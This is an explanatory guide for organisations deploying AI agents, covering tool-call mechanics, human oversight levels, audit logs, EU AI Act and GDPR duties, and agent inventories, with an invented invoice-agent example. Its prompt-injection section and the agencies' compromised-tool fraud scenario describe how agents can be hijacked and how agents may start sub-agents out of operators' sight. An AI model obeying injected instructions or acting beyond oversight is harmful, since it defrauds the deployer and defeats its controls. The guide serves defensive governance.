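# Overseeing and auditing AI agents connected to company systems: duties, workload and workable controls for deployers

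## AI agents connected to company systems, and what overseeing them involves

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to plan several steps and carries them out by calling tools. Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question and stops, an agent works in a loop. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes it as planning, acting, observing the result, adjusting and repeating until it finishes the task or needs a person's input. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gives the example of an employee who asks an agent to file the receipts from a business trip. The agent transcribes each receipt photo, picks out the amount and vendor, chooses an expense category and submits the claim through the company's system. If the system flags a hotel bill for exceeding the nightly cap, the agent may pause and ask whether to look up the expense policy before trying again.

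There is no generally agreed definition of an AI agent. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), instead describes features that agents commonly share. They plan, decide and act with some independence, over several steps, towards a goal that a user sets. What an agent can do inside a company depends on its connected systems, meaning the applications, such as email or accounting, that it can read from or change.

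The EU's AI Act, quoted in the law firm Taylor Wessing's guide *Obligations on deployers*, defines a deployer as an organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority. The provider is the organisation that develops the system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. A company that builds and uses its own agents is both. IMDA holds that deployers remain accountable for what their agents do, even when outside firms supply the model, the platform or the tools.

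### The example company

The running example is Tarnbrook, an invented wholesale company with invented figures. It buys an invoice agent from a software firm, so Tarnbrook is the deployer and the firm is the provider. The agent reads supplier emails, checks the accounting system, edits supplier records and prepares payments.

The agent handles 400 invoices a day and makes six tool calls for each. A tool call is one request by an agent to a connected system. The first four calls only read the email, the attached invoice, the supplier's record and the matching purchase order. The fifth updates the supplier's record, usually with just the invoice number and date, but sometimes with a new address or bank account. The sixth prepares a payment, which then waits in the accounting system for release. That makes 2,400 tool calls a day, of which 800 change something, and 48,000 over a month of 20 working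 days. Tarnbrook later has 40 such agents, 12 connected systems and 2,000 staff.

Tarnbrook's agent cannot release payments, because accountants separate duties so that no one person controls a transaction from start to finish. *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can't Break*, a trade press report from PYMNTS, warns that an agent able to create vendors, approve invoices and release payments removes that separation. Tarnbrook's agent still comes close to removing it. If the agent changes a supplier's bank account in the morning and prepares a payment in the afternoon, the person who releases the money sees an ordinary payment to a familiar supplier.

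In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, six cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. That advice weighs against Tarnbrook's use, because an agent that can change where money goes is hard to call low-risk. IMDA is more permissive and asks organisations to weigh the risk of each use and match the controls to it. Its case studies include a payroll agent that handles salary payments at the Hong Kong firm Terminal 3. A deployer in Tarnbrook's position is choosing IMDA's approach and needs controls that match the risk.

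### One tool call, from request to result

Suppose an accounts clerk at Tarnbrook types "process this morning's invoices", and the agent reaches the sixth call for one of them, the payment. Products differ in how they connect agents to company systems. A common method is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic created and later donated to the Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation. MCP calls the application in which the clerk types the "host". The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) describes a design in which the host runs a separate "client" for each connector, which the standard calls a "server". Each connector gives access to a particular application or data source.

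Before the work starts, the client requests a list of tools from each connector. Every tool has a name, a description and a schema, which formally defines the inputs it accepts. The payment tool's inputs might be a supplier number, an invoice number and an amount. The connector may leave out tools that the credential it receives doesn't permit, so an agent with a read-only credential might never receive the payment tool.

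The host then gives the model the clerk's request, the host's standing instructions and the tool list. The model cannot access the accounting system directly, so it produces structured text that names the payment tool and fills in the inputs: supplier 1182, invoice 5540, €1,260. Even without an attacker, the model can make errors at this step, such as naming a tool that does not exist, choosing the wrong tool, or choosing the right one with the wrong amount.

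The host then decides what to do with this text. It can pass the call on, refuse it, or show it to the clerk and wait, so this is the natural place for an approval checkpoint. MCP does not enforce the wait. The specification, in the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), states that a person "should" always be able to deny a call, which in technical standards is a recommendation, not a requirement. It also leaves the form of user interaction to the application's developer. Two products can therefore both conform to MCP when only one asks the clerk for approval, so a deployer has to test whether a product pauses.

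If the call goes ahead, the client sends it to the connector with a credential, a secret key or token that shows whose authority the request is made under. The vendor Arcade describes a set-up in which every request carries the individual user's token. This is called delegated access, and it means the agent acts for the clerk and can do no more than she can. Alternatively, the agent can have its own account, known as an agent identity. IMDA advises organisations to record whether an agent is acting for a user or under its own identity. If the agent used the clerk's login instead, the accounting system would record her as the author of payments she had never seen.

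The connector checks the inputs and the caller's rights, as the MCP specification requires, and passes the request to the accounting system in that system's own format. The accounting system applies its own rules, such as which accounts may create payments. It then creates the draft payment and returns a reference number, which the connector and client pass back to the host. The host adds it to the model's input, and the model generates the next step.

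Two features of MCP matter for oversight. First, MCP separates malformed requests from errors in carrying out a valid one, such as a breach of a business rule, and recommends feeding the second kind back to the model so that it can correct itself and retry. This is sensible for a date in the wrong format, but riskier when the error is "amount exceeds purchase order", because a retry with a smaller amount may succeed and leave the supplier's invoice half paid, with nobody aware of the original mismatch. Second, the July 2026 version of the standard abolished sessions, so each request is now sent independently, with its own version number and client identity (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The connector therefore cannot tell from the connection alone that six calls belonged to one invoice. Tarnbrook would need the host, or a reference number attached to every call, to link them.

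A computer-use agent instead works through a screen and browser as a person would, by clicking and typing. IMDA notes that this greatly widens what the agent can reach. Because the agent has no defined tools, the deployer has no short list of permitted calls to check.

### What an agent can read, change and undo

Read access lets an agent retrieve information from a system, and write access lets it change what the system holds. A tool's own label is weak evidence of which kind of access it gives. The MCP specification requires host applications to treat a tool's description of its own behaviour as untrusted unless it comes from a trusted connector.

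An action is reversible if someone can easily restore the earlier state. IMDA contrasts an agent that schedules meetings, which it can reschedule, with one that emails people outside the company. Actions are often reversible only for a limited time. Tarnbrook can easily correct a supplier's bank account until the next payment run, but after that it has to get the money back from whoever received it. Reading can also have irreversible effects, since no one can recall a confidential file once it has left the company.

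Irreversible actions appear to be rare. For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic used Claude to classify a sample of 998,481 tool calls made through its public interface for developers. About 0.8% seemed irreversible, 80% came from agents with at least one visible safeguard, and 73% seemed to have a person involved in some way. The sample covers one provider's models, and nearly half of it was software engineering, where undoing a change is routine. At 0.8%, Tarnbrook's agent would make 19 irreversible calls a day. That is probably a poor guide to its exposure, because it prepares 400 payments a day and each becomes hard to undo once someone releases it.

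Prompt injection makes write access more dangerous. It occurs when an agent follows instructions hidden in content it reads. Anthropic's example is an email telling the agent to forward the last ten messages to an outside address. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* that the problem persists because the underlying technology does not distinguish between instructions and data, and defences try to add that distinction on top. Outsiders write every supplier email that Tarnbrook's agent opens, so an attacker who wants to redirect a payment needs only the address of the accounts inbox and wording that works, without any password.

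### Four levels of human involvement

IMDA distinguishes an agent's action-space from its autonomy. An agent's tools and permissions determine its action-space, the range of things it can do. Its autonomy is how far it decides for itself how to reach a goal, and depends on its instructions and on how closely people are involved. An agent can have a large action-space and little autonomy, or the reverse. IMDA sets out four levels of human involvement.

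| Level | What the person does | Tarnbrook's invoice agent at this level |
|---|---|---|
| Agent proposes, human operates | Reviews and approves every action | A clerk approves all 2,400 tool calls a day, including each email the agent opens |
| Agent and human collaborate | Approves significant steps, such as writing to a database or making a payment, and can pause the agent or take over at any time | A clerk approves the 800 calls a day that change something |
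| Agent operates, human approves | Approves only critical steps or failures, such as deleting a database or paying more than a set amount | A clerk sees payments above a limit and invoices the agent could not process |
| Agent operates, human observes | Approves nothing in advance, but may audit actions afterwards | The agent works through all 400 invoices, and a reviewer checks some of them later |

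The scheme draws on *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), which describes five roles for the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. IMDA has no separate level for the consultant. Feng et al. argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from the agent's capability. On that view, a better model does not move Tarnbrook's agent down the table unless someone at the company or the software firm decides to move it.

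One agent can also operate at different levels for different actions. Anthropic lets users of its Claude apps mark each action as always allowed, needing approval or blocked. Tencent's coding agent CodeBuddy, one of IMDA's case studies, reads files without asking but by default needs approval to edit them. Tarnbrook could set its agent to the fourth level for reading purchase orders and the second for any change of bank account.

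The level of oversight set on paper may not last in practice. Among users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, those with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with no manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions; by 750 sessions, the share was above 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic takes this as a sign that they had moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That may well be right for programmers following their own work, but a clerk handling hundreds of other people's invoices has less reason to watch closely, and the attention each invoice gets soon depends on the clerk's workload.

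### Oversight and audit

Human oversight means arrangements by which people can understand, check, stop and correct what an AI system does. The EU AI Act requires it for high-risk systems, which fall into categories such as recruitment or credit scoring and carry the Act's strictest duties. Under Article 14, as published on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people assigned to oversee such a system must be able to understand what it can and cannot do and monitor its operation. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) adds that the article also requires them to be able to interpret outputs correctly, stay alert to automation bias (the tendency to trust an automated system too much), override a decision, and halt the system with a stop button or similar control. Deployers can use this list to test their oversight of any agent, even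 where the law does not require it.

Anthropic's researchers conclude that effective oversight means being in a position to intervene when it matters, which does not require a person to approve every action. A clerk who approves 800 changes a day but cannot see why the agent proposed them, or cannot pause the agent, has less oversight than one might assume from the number of approvals.

Auditing is a separate job. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, defines *audit* as an independent review of records and activities to assess whether controls are adequate and whether people followed policy. An audit therefore needs an audit log, a protected record of who or what took each action, when and with what authority. It also needs an examiner who did not run the process.

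Suppose a forged email leads Tarnbrook's agent to change a supplier's bank account. Oversight allows a clerk to notice the change the same day, see which email prompted it, restore the old account number and pause the agent. Audit allows a reviewer three months later to establish which credential the agent used, who, if anyone, approved the change, and whether the check on new bank accounts worked for every other supplier that quarter. A company can have one without the other. An alert clerk can stop the fraud, but without a log the company may be unable to show its accountants that it was the only one. A complete log does not prevent losses during the year if nobody reads it until year-end.

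AI agents are harder to audit than ordinary software. The six agencies point out that an agent may start secondary tasks or create sub-agents out of the operator's sight, that identical prompts can lead to different actions, and that the logs are long and repetitive. They also describe an attack on a procurement agent with broad access to finance, email and contracts. The attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's access, alters contracts and approves payments. Because every log entry carries the trusted agent's identity, the record looks legitimate and the fraud takes longer to find. To catch it, a reviewer would have to check the log against a source the agent could not alter, such as the signed contract or a phone call to the supplier.

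## Which legal duties apply to the deploying organisation

The EU AI Act has no separate category for AI agents. Its duties depend on what a system is for and whom it affects, so two agents that run on the same model can fall under very different rules. Laws on data protection, employment and finance also apply. A deployer therefore has to work out its duties for each agent separately.

The AI Act is mostly about effects on people, and Tarnbrook's invoice agent deals mostly with companies, so suppose Tarnbrook also buys a recruitment agent from a specialist software firm. Each month this agent reads 300 applications for ten vacancies, ranks the candidates for each vacancy and books interviews with the top five, or 50 interviews in total. Recruiters can change the ranking, and a hiring manager makes the final choice.

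### Finding the duties for one agent

Tarnbrook first needs to establish what each agent is for. The AI Act defines a system's intended purpose as the use the provider intends, according to its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), if a provider presents a product as suitable for almost any task and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, those uses form part of its intended purpose and the product is high-risk. Excluding recruitment in the terms of service doesn't help a provider whose sales pages promote the product for sorting CVs. Tarnbrook should keep dated copies of each agent's manual, contract and marketing pages in case the vendor rewrites them.

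Whether an agent counts as high-risk also depends on whom it affects and what it assesses. Several high-risk categories cover only the assessment of natural persons, meaning human beings, not companies. Freelancers and sole traders are natural persons, so an agent that deals only with suppliers may still deal with people covered by these categories. In the European Commission's example, a tool that rates companies from their balance sheets falls outside the credit-scoring category as long as its purpose does not include evaluating anyone's personal finances.

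The AI Act covers deployers established in the EU, and deployers elsewhere if the system's output is used in the EU. For example, it would cover a recruitment team in London that uses AI to rank candidates for a job in Dublin. The text below assumes that Tarnbrook is an EU company. If applicants are in other countries, the laws of those countries may also apply.

The company must then check whether it has become the provider. Article 25 of the Act gives a deployer the provider's duties if it puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. The last of these is the easiest to do by accident. *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (Data Protection Report, 2026), a legal commentary, gives the example of an organisation that creates an agent to sift CVs or manage performance. Tarnbrook bought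 a product sold for recruitment, so it remains the deployer. If its personnel staff had instead told a general office assistant to rank applicants, Tarnbrook would probably be the provider of a high-risk system.

Before anyone uses the system, a provider must prepare detailed technical documentation, assess and declare that the system meets the AI Act's requirements, affix the CE mark and register the system in an EU database. Data Protection Report warns that compiling the documentation after development is harder. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, obliges the original provider to give a new provider technical documentation, information about known failures and access for testing. This obligation does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. Vendors have an obvious reason to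 include such a clause, and a deployer that ignores it could end up with a provider's duties but without the documents needed to meet them.

### Why the invoice agent is outside the high-risk list and the recruitment agent is inside

Most office agents can become high-risk only through Annex III of the Act. A separate route covers regulated products, such as machines and medical devices, and their safety components. Annex III names eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Within each area, only the listed uses count. The European Commission treats the list as exhaustive, and only a formal amendment can change it.

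Processing supplier invoices is not on the list, so the invoice agent is not high-risk, however much money it can move. The Act's categories are meant to protect health, safety and fundamental rights. A fraudulent payment of €100,000 would hurt Tarnbrook badly, but the Act leaves the company to manage that risk.

The invoice agent could still fall under Annex III if Tarnbrook extends it. The draft guidelines leave out systems that evaluate tenders, but only if the system does not in effect select or exclude a self-employed person. If the agent began ranking freelance suppliers by reliability and steering work to the best, it would be close to the Commission's high-risk example of a platform that ranks self-employed service providers. Overseeing the agent could also bring a system under Annex III, which covers systems that monitor or evaluate workers' performance and behaviour. An AI tool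 that reads the approval records and scores clerks on their speed or error rate would probably be covered. The Commission excludes tools that an employer uses exclusively to meet an external legal obligation, or purely to protect company assets, so whether such a tool is high-risk also depends on why Tarnbrook analyses those records.

The recruitment agent is much easier to classify. Annex III covers systems intended for recruitment or selection, including filtering applications and evaluating candidates. The European Commission treats any scoring or ranking that appreciably influences the process as covered, and its first practical example is a tool that ranks applicants for recruiters who can override it.

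Under the draft, the hiring manager's final say does not take Tarnbrook's agent out of the high-risk category. Classification depends on the system's intended purpose, and putting a person in the process does not change that purpose. The Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so oversight can't also be a reason to exempt them.

Article 6(3) contains an exemption, called the filter in the draft, for systems that perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of finished human work, detect patterns in past decisions without replacing them, or prepare for a later assessment. A system that produces a specific recommendation about a case does more than prepare. The exemption also excludes any system that profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate things like their likely performance at work. The recruitment agent does not qualify, because it makes specific recommendations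 about candidates and profiles them by ranking their suitability.

Providers apply the filter to their own products. A provider that relies on it must document its reasoning and register the system, and the Commission encourages buyers to check the entry. If the exemption holds, neither the provider's nor the deployer's high-risk duties apply. Market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that enforce the Act, can re-examine the classification and impose penalties if a provider misclassified a system to avoid the rules.

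If Tarnbrook instead bought three agents, one to read applications, one to rank candidates and one to book interviews, the reading and scheduling agents might well be exempt when taken alone. The European Commission's examples of exempt tools include software that organises CVs into a searchable database and software that schedules interviews around people's calendars. But the draft treats several systems as one if together they materially influence a decision about a person, and it expressly includes agents that coordinate through linked actions. If the ranking agent works from what the reading agent extracted, both are part of a high-risk system.

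The draft is less clear about the scheduler. One paragraph could exempt a procedural component that is separable and contributes nothing to the assessment. Another appears to deny the exemption to any system that is part of an interconnected set-up such as agentic AI. A scheduler that takes its list of names from a recruiter might be exempt if the final text keeps the broader exemption. One that automatically books the ranking agent's top five is unlikely to be exempt, because no person intervenes between the ranking and the booking.

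All of this rests on draft guidelines that the Commission published on 19 May 2026. Even the final version will not be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a vendor's guide, reports that the Commission extended the consultation to 23 July and plans to adopt the final version by the end of the year. By early December 2026, no final version seems to have appeared of these guidelines or of those the Commission has announced on deployers' duties and on Article 25. The July amendment also requires the Commission to issue guidelines on Article 26, but sets no date for them. Tarnbrook can safely classify its two agents now, since neither is a borderline case, but it should recheck any agent whose status depends on the exemption.

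### What Article 26 asks of a deployer

Article 26 sets out the duties of deployers of high-risk systems. It will apply to the recruitment agent but not the invoice agent. Most of its twelve paragraphs, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, apply to an ordinary private company.

The deployer must take technical and organisational measures to use the system according to the provider's instructions. For an agent, this duty also covers its settings and tools. If the instructions limit the recruitment agent to criteria that a recruiter has entered, personnel staff may not let the agent draw up its own criteria.

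The deployer must assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. A junior recruiter who notices a strange ranking but needs a director's permission to set it aside lacks that authority. Support presumably includes time. At four minutes each, reading all 300 applications takes 20 hours a month, and a recruiter with two hours to spare can read 30. The Act leaves the deployer free to organise its own staff, so it does not set a number of overseers or a share of cases to review.

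The deployer must also make sure that input data is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose, to the extent that it controls the data. Tarnbrook controls the job criteria and any past hiring records it gives the agent as examples, but not what applicants write in their CVs. If a department has hired almost only men for ten years, its records are a poor guide to who would do the job well.

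While the agent is in use, Tarnbrook must monitor it as the instructions describe and pass relevant information to the provider. If Tarnbrook has reason to think that the agent presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and tell the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay. After a serious incident, it must immediately inform the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. Suspending use is hard for a company that has let its manual process lapse, because 300 applications will still arrive the next month.

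Deployers must keep the logs that the system generates automatically for a period suited to its purpose, and for at least six months, unless other EU or national law provides otherwise. This applies only to logs under the deployer's control. An agent's logs are often stored on the vendor's servers, and a contract that leaves them there may reduce Tarnbrook's legal duty but also deprive it of evidence. Six months can be too short for recruitment, because an applicant may learn in the eighth month that software ranked her last and want to know why. But data protection law requires Tarnbrook to delete personal data it no longer needs, so the company has to choose a retention period and write down its reasons.

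Two duties require deployers to inform people. Before using a high-risk system at the workplace, an employer must inform workers' representatives and the workers it will affect, who at Tarnbrook would include employees applying for internal posts. Deployers of Annex III systems that make decisions about people, or help to make them, must also tell those people that the system is being used. At Tarnbrook that means all 300 applicants, including the 50 who get an interview. The paragraph doesn't specify the wording or timing, but a notice on the application page would reach all applicants before the agent processes their applications.

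Tarnbrook must also cooperate with the authorities and use the information the provider supplies when it carries out a data protection impact assessment. Public authorities must also check that a system is in the EU database and not use it if it isn't. Article 27 requires a separate assessment of the effects on fundamental rights, mainly from public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and firms that score people's credit or price their life and health insurance. A private wholesaler does not need one for recruitment. Under the July 2026 amendment, organisations that do need one may refer to their data protection assessment in it, which should save some duplicate work.

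### What Article 14 requires an overseer to be able to do

Article 14 addresses providers, who must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The provider builds some oversight measures into the product and identifies others for the deployer to put in place. How well Tarnbrook's recruiters can oversee the agent therefore depends heavily on the product Tarnbrook buys, and it is best to test the product before signing the contract. For the recruitment agent, the abilities in Article 14 might translate as follows.

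| The overseer must be able to | What this takes for the recruitment agent |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice anomalies | Test results for the kinds of job Tarnbrook fills, and a view of how rankings change from month to month |
| Stay aware of automation bias | Reading some applications before seeing the agent's ranking |
| Interpret the output correctly | The reasons for each rank, and an explanation of what the score does not measure |
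| Disregard, override or reverse the output | Access to all 300 applications, and a way to change a rank without anyone's permission |
| Interrupt the system so that it halts in a safe state | A control that stops new bookings and leaves existing interviews in the calendar |

A recruiter who sees only the agent's top five applications can catch a weak candidate ranked too high. She needs access to all the applications to catch a strong candidate ranked thirtieth, whose rights the Act is meant to protect.

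One objection to Article 14 is that it assumes a person can follow a system's behaviour as it happens and stop it in time. That assumption suits a system that gives one answer and waits, but an agent may make dozens of tool calls in a minute and send an email before the overseer has read the first call. A stop button prevents further actions but does not undo earlier ones. If the agent hands work to other agents, the overseer may not even see where an action took place.

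The provider can make the agent wait for confirmation before any action with serious consequences, and build in undo functions for the rest. Article 14 supports this approach, since it asks for measures in proportion to the system's risks, autonomy and context, and does not prescribe continuous observation. The approach seems right for the recruitment agent's actions. Tarnbrook can make every rejection wait for a recruiter's approval, and the recruiter can cancel a mistaken booking and apologise.

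Human confirmation works less well for the agent's judgements. If the agent slightly underrates applicants who have taken career breaks, no single action is clearly wrong, so a recruiter has nothing to refuse or undo. Finding that kind of fault requires comparing hundreds of applications afterwards. Confirmation also works only if the person confirming has time to think, and the Act gives no figure for how many confirmations a person can handle properly.

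### What applies now, and what applies from December 2027

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union postponed them through an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July. The main reason was that providers lacked technical standards to follow. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one harmonised standard, on quality management, in October 2026, and the rest were still in development.

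| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain AI practices, and the AI literacy duty |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including the transparency duties in Article 50 |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans on AI-generated intimate images without consent and child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for Annex III systems, including Articles 14 and 26 |
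| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products |

Tarnbrook therefore has until 2 December 2027 to meet Article 26 for the recruitment agent. Some rules already apply to all its agents. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists emotion recognition in workplaces among the banned practices, so an agent that infers from employees' voices whether they are frustrated is unlawful now, however closely humans oversee it.

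The AI literacy duty in Article 4 also applies to all AI systems. It originally required providers and deployers to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff. Since July 2026 they have only had to take measures to support its development, and they need not guarantee any specific level for any individual. Training still has to suit the staff's knowledge and the context of use, so the clerks who handle invoices and the recruiters who handle rankings probably need different courses. This change does not affect Article 26, which will still require competent and trained overseers for the recruitment agent.

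Article 50's main transparency rule for agents applies to providers, who must design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. A company that builds its own agent must meet this rule itself. If the recruitment agent exchanges emails with candidates about interview times, Tarnbrook should check that the messages make clear that they come from an AI. Deployers have their own duties when they publish deepfakes, publish AI-written text on matters of public interest without human review, or use emotion recognition or biometric categorisation. Neither of Tarnbrook's agents does any of this.

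#### Older systems that keep changing

Under a transitional rule in Article 111, the Act covers operators of high-risk systems placed on the market or put into service before the high-risk rules start to apply only if the system's design changes significantly after that date. For Annex III systems, the cut-off is now 2 December 2027. According to the amending regulation, the date of the first unit of a given type and model determines whether the transitional rule applies. A copy that Tarnbrook installs in 2028 can therefore benefit if the vendor first sold the same model in 2027 and has not changed its design.

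This suits a product that stays the same for years, which agents rarely do. The vendor may replace the underlying model twice a year, add tools, rewrite the standing instructions and connect new systems. The amending regulation does not define a significant change in design, so it is hard to say which of these would qualify. Replacing the model that ranks the candidates probably would, while correcting the layout of an email probably would not. Many changes between these two are open to argument, and the vendor may not tell its customers about every change.

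A deployer that hopes to rely on the rule should ask the vendor for a dated list of changes and keep its own list of settings. For most agents, though, it seems unwise to plan on an exemption that an ordinary update could end. The exemption also wouldn't help if Tarnbrook added ranking in 2028 to an agent that previously only sorted CVs, since the new purpose could make Tarnbrook a provider under Article 25. Public authorities must in any case bring older high-risk systems into line by 2 August 2030.

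#### Penalties

A breach of Article 26 can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to Standard Intelligence's *Deployer Handbook*. For large companies the limit is the higher of the two, which is the percentage once turnover exceeds €500 million. For small and medium-sized firms it is the lower. In July 2026 the European Union extended the lower limit to "small mid-caps", a category for firms with fewer than 750 employees. Tarnbrook has 2,000 staff, so it does not qualify for the lower limit. Breaches of Article 50 carry the same maximum fines. The Act's list of fines does not include the literacy duty, so any penalty for breaching that duty depends on national law.

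### Data protection law applies to both agents

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies whenever an agent processes personal data, whether or not the agent is high-risk under the AI Act, and it has no grace period for AI. The invoice agent handles the names and email addresses of suppliers' staff and the bank details of sole traders. Tarnbrook decides why and how the agent uses this data, so it is the "controller" and remains responsible for what the agent does. It needs a legal basis for the processing, must limit the data to what the task requires, and needs a contract with the software firm that processes the data on its behalf. If a prompt injection made the agent send supplier records to an outsider, Tarnbrook would normally have to notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach was unlikely to put the people concerned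 at risk.

For the recruitment agent, Article 22 of the GDPR is the more demanding provision. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for human intervention and contest the decision.

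The hiring manager may decide which of the 50 interviewed applicants to hire, with the agent only advising. But if no recruiter has looked at the applications of the 250 people who get no interview, the agent seems to have made the decision. The EU's Court of Justice took a similar approach in its 2023 SCHUFA judgment on credit scores, which held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision when a third party draws strongly on it. Tarnbrook should assume that Article 22 applies unless a recruiter really considers the applications lower down the list and sometimes changes the result.

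The GDPR also requires an impact assessment before processing that is likely to pose a high risk to people, such as systematic ranking of job applicants. Data protection authorities have published notes on agents in 2026, which interpret the GDPR but cannot add duties to it. Tarnbrook can do the GDPR assessment now and reuse much of it for the AI Act in 2027.

### Other countries and financial firms

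In the United States, the rules for a recruitment agent depend on where the applicants are. Colorado passed a law in 2024 on AI in consequential decisions, including hiring, and in 2025 postponed its start. Older summaries may be out of date, so a company that recruits there should work from the current statute on automated decisions. New York City already requires employers to have an automated hiring tool independently audited for bias within the year before they use it, and to notify candidates who live in the city. California's employment rules require employers to keep data from automated decision systems for four years, compared with the AI Act's six-month minimum for logs. A company that recruits in all these places will probably find it simplest to apply the longest retention period and the earliest notice deadline everywhere, subject to the GDPR's limits on keeping data about people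 in the EU.

Supervisors already regulate how banks, insurers and brokers control their operations, so the AI Act lets financial institutions fulfil its monitoring duty by complying with the internal governance rules of EU financial services law. They keep the logs with the records that law already requires. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act also requires financial firms to keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers, which would include a contract for an agent bought from a software firm.

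Elsewhere, regulators mostly apply existing rules. FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, reminded its members in 2024 that its rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other tool. Its supervision rule requires each firm to maintain a system for supervising its staff's activities, and the firm keeps final responsibility. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority makes named senior managers accountable for particular areas of a firm's business. An agent that prepares payments at a British bank therefore falls within a senior manager's area of responsibility, even if that manager doesn't know the agent exists.

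Tarnbrook is a wholesaler, so none of these financial rules apply to it directly. It may still encounter them in contracts, for example if its bank asks how it controls the software that creates payment files.

### Guidance that does not bind

The two documents that deal most directly with agents are not law, and no authority can fine Tarnbrook for departing from them. Singapore's IMDA first published its framework for agentic AI in January 2026 and issued version 1.5 in May. It is a voluntary model for organisations to adapt and covers the whole life of an agent, from assessing the risks to training users. The guidance from the six cyber security agencies, dated 1 May 2026, concentrates on security, including what an agent can reach, who might take it over, and how an organisation would notice.

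This guidance matters most where the law requires least. The AI Act will regulate the recruitment agent in detail but imposes almost no duties on a deployer of the invoice agent, even though the invoice agent is the one that can send money to a criminal. Tarnbrook will get its practical standards for that agent from this guidance, its accountants and its insurer. Guidance can also gain legal force indirectly, because a customer may write it into a contract, and after a loss a court may consider what precautions a careful company would have taken. A company that decides not to follow a recommendation, such as the agencies' advice to keep agents to low-risk tasks, should record who made that decision and which controls it chose instead.

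## Listing the agents, ranking their risk and naming their owners

A deployer can't restrict or audit an agent it doesn't know about, so the work starts with an agent register, a list of every agent with its purpose, access and owner. Article 26 of the AI Act doesn't explicitly require one. But Sharma argues in *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* that without one, a deployer will struggle to show that it followed the provider's instructions, assigned overseers, monitored the system and kept its logs. Sharma has assessed about a dozen organisations for compliance with the Act. When he asks a room to name every AI system in use, people list three or four. Then the personnel team mentions a screening tool it is trying out, and the legal team mentions software that classifies contracts.

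The same thing happens at Tarnbrook. Its IT department can name nine agents, but the company has 40.

### Where agents hide

David Baum, who heads a company that sells AI governance software, says in TechTarget's *The AI agent governance gap* that vendors are adding agents to products companies already subscribe to, and that many of these agents are on by default. One application may contain as many as ten agents, each with its own access to data.

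Other agents begin as staff experiments. A developer builds an agent to save time, colleagues come to depend on it, and the developer changes jobs without turning it off. Departments also connect agents to outside tools, and sometimes to another department's systems. In a survey by the governance software company OneTrust, 33% of respondents said that employees had used unapproved AI tools, according to Help Net Security's *Your employees are already using AI tools you never approved* (2026).

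Automations that run under a person's account are the hardest to spot, because connected systems record their actions as that person's. Baum adds that the usual server inventory doesn't list agents. In the access-management system, an agent looks like a user, and nothing there shows that software is using the person's permissions 200 times an hour.

IMDA uses the term "agent sprawl" for agents that multiply without central management. It warns that organisations then lose track of where agents came from, and that agents of different generations may not work well together.

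### Finding them

Tarnbrook first needs a rule for what to list. A workable rule is to list any software in which an AI model chooses which calls to make to a connected system. That covers an email assistant that looks up orders before drafting a reply, but not a chatbot with no access to company data or a script that copies files on a fixed schedule. If 30 buyers use the same assistant with the same rights, one entry is enough. If five of them have a version that can also place orders, that version needs its own entry.

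| Where Tarnbrook looks | What turns up | New agents |
|---|---|---|
| The IT department's own list | Agents that IT installed or approved | 9 |
| Access grants in the 12 connected systems | Automations that hold keys or permissions | 12 |
| Purchasing records and expense claims | Agents inside software that departments subscribe to | 10 |
| Staff declarations | Experiments and personal automations | 6 |
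| Network traffic | Programs on company machines that call AI models | 3 |

Access grants are a good place to start the list of agents. When someone connects an agent to a mailbox or database, the system normally records the permission, and an administrator can list these records together with any keys and service accounts (accounts for software, not people). An agent that logs in with an employee's own password leaves no such record. The only clue may be unusual activity on that employee's account, such as hundreds of files opened in an hour or work at three in the morning.

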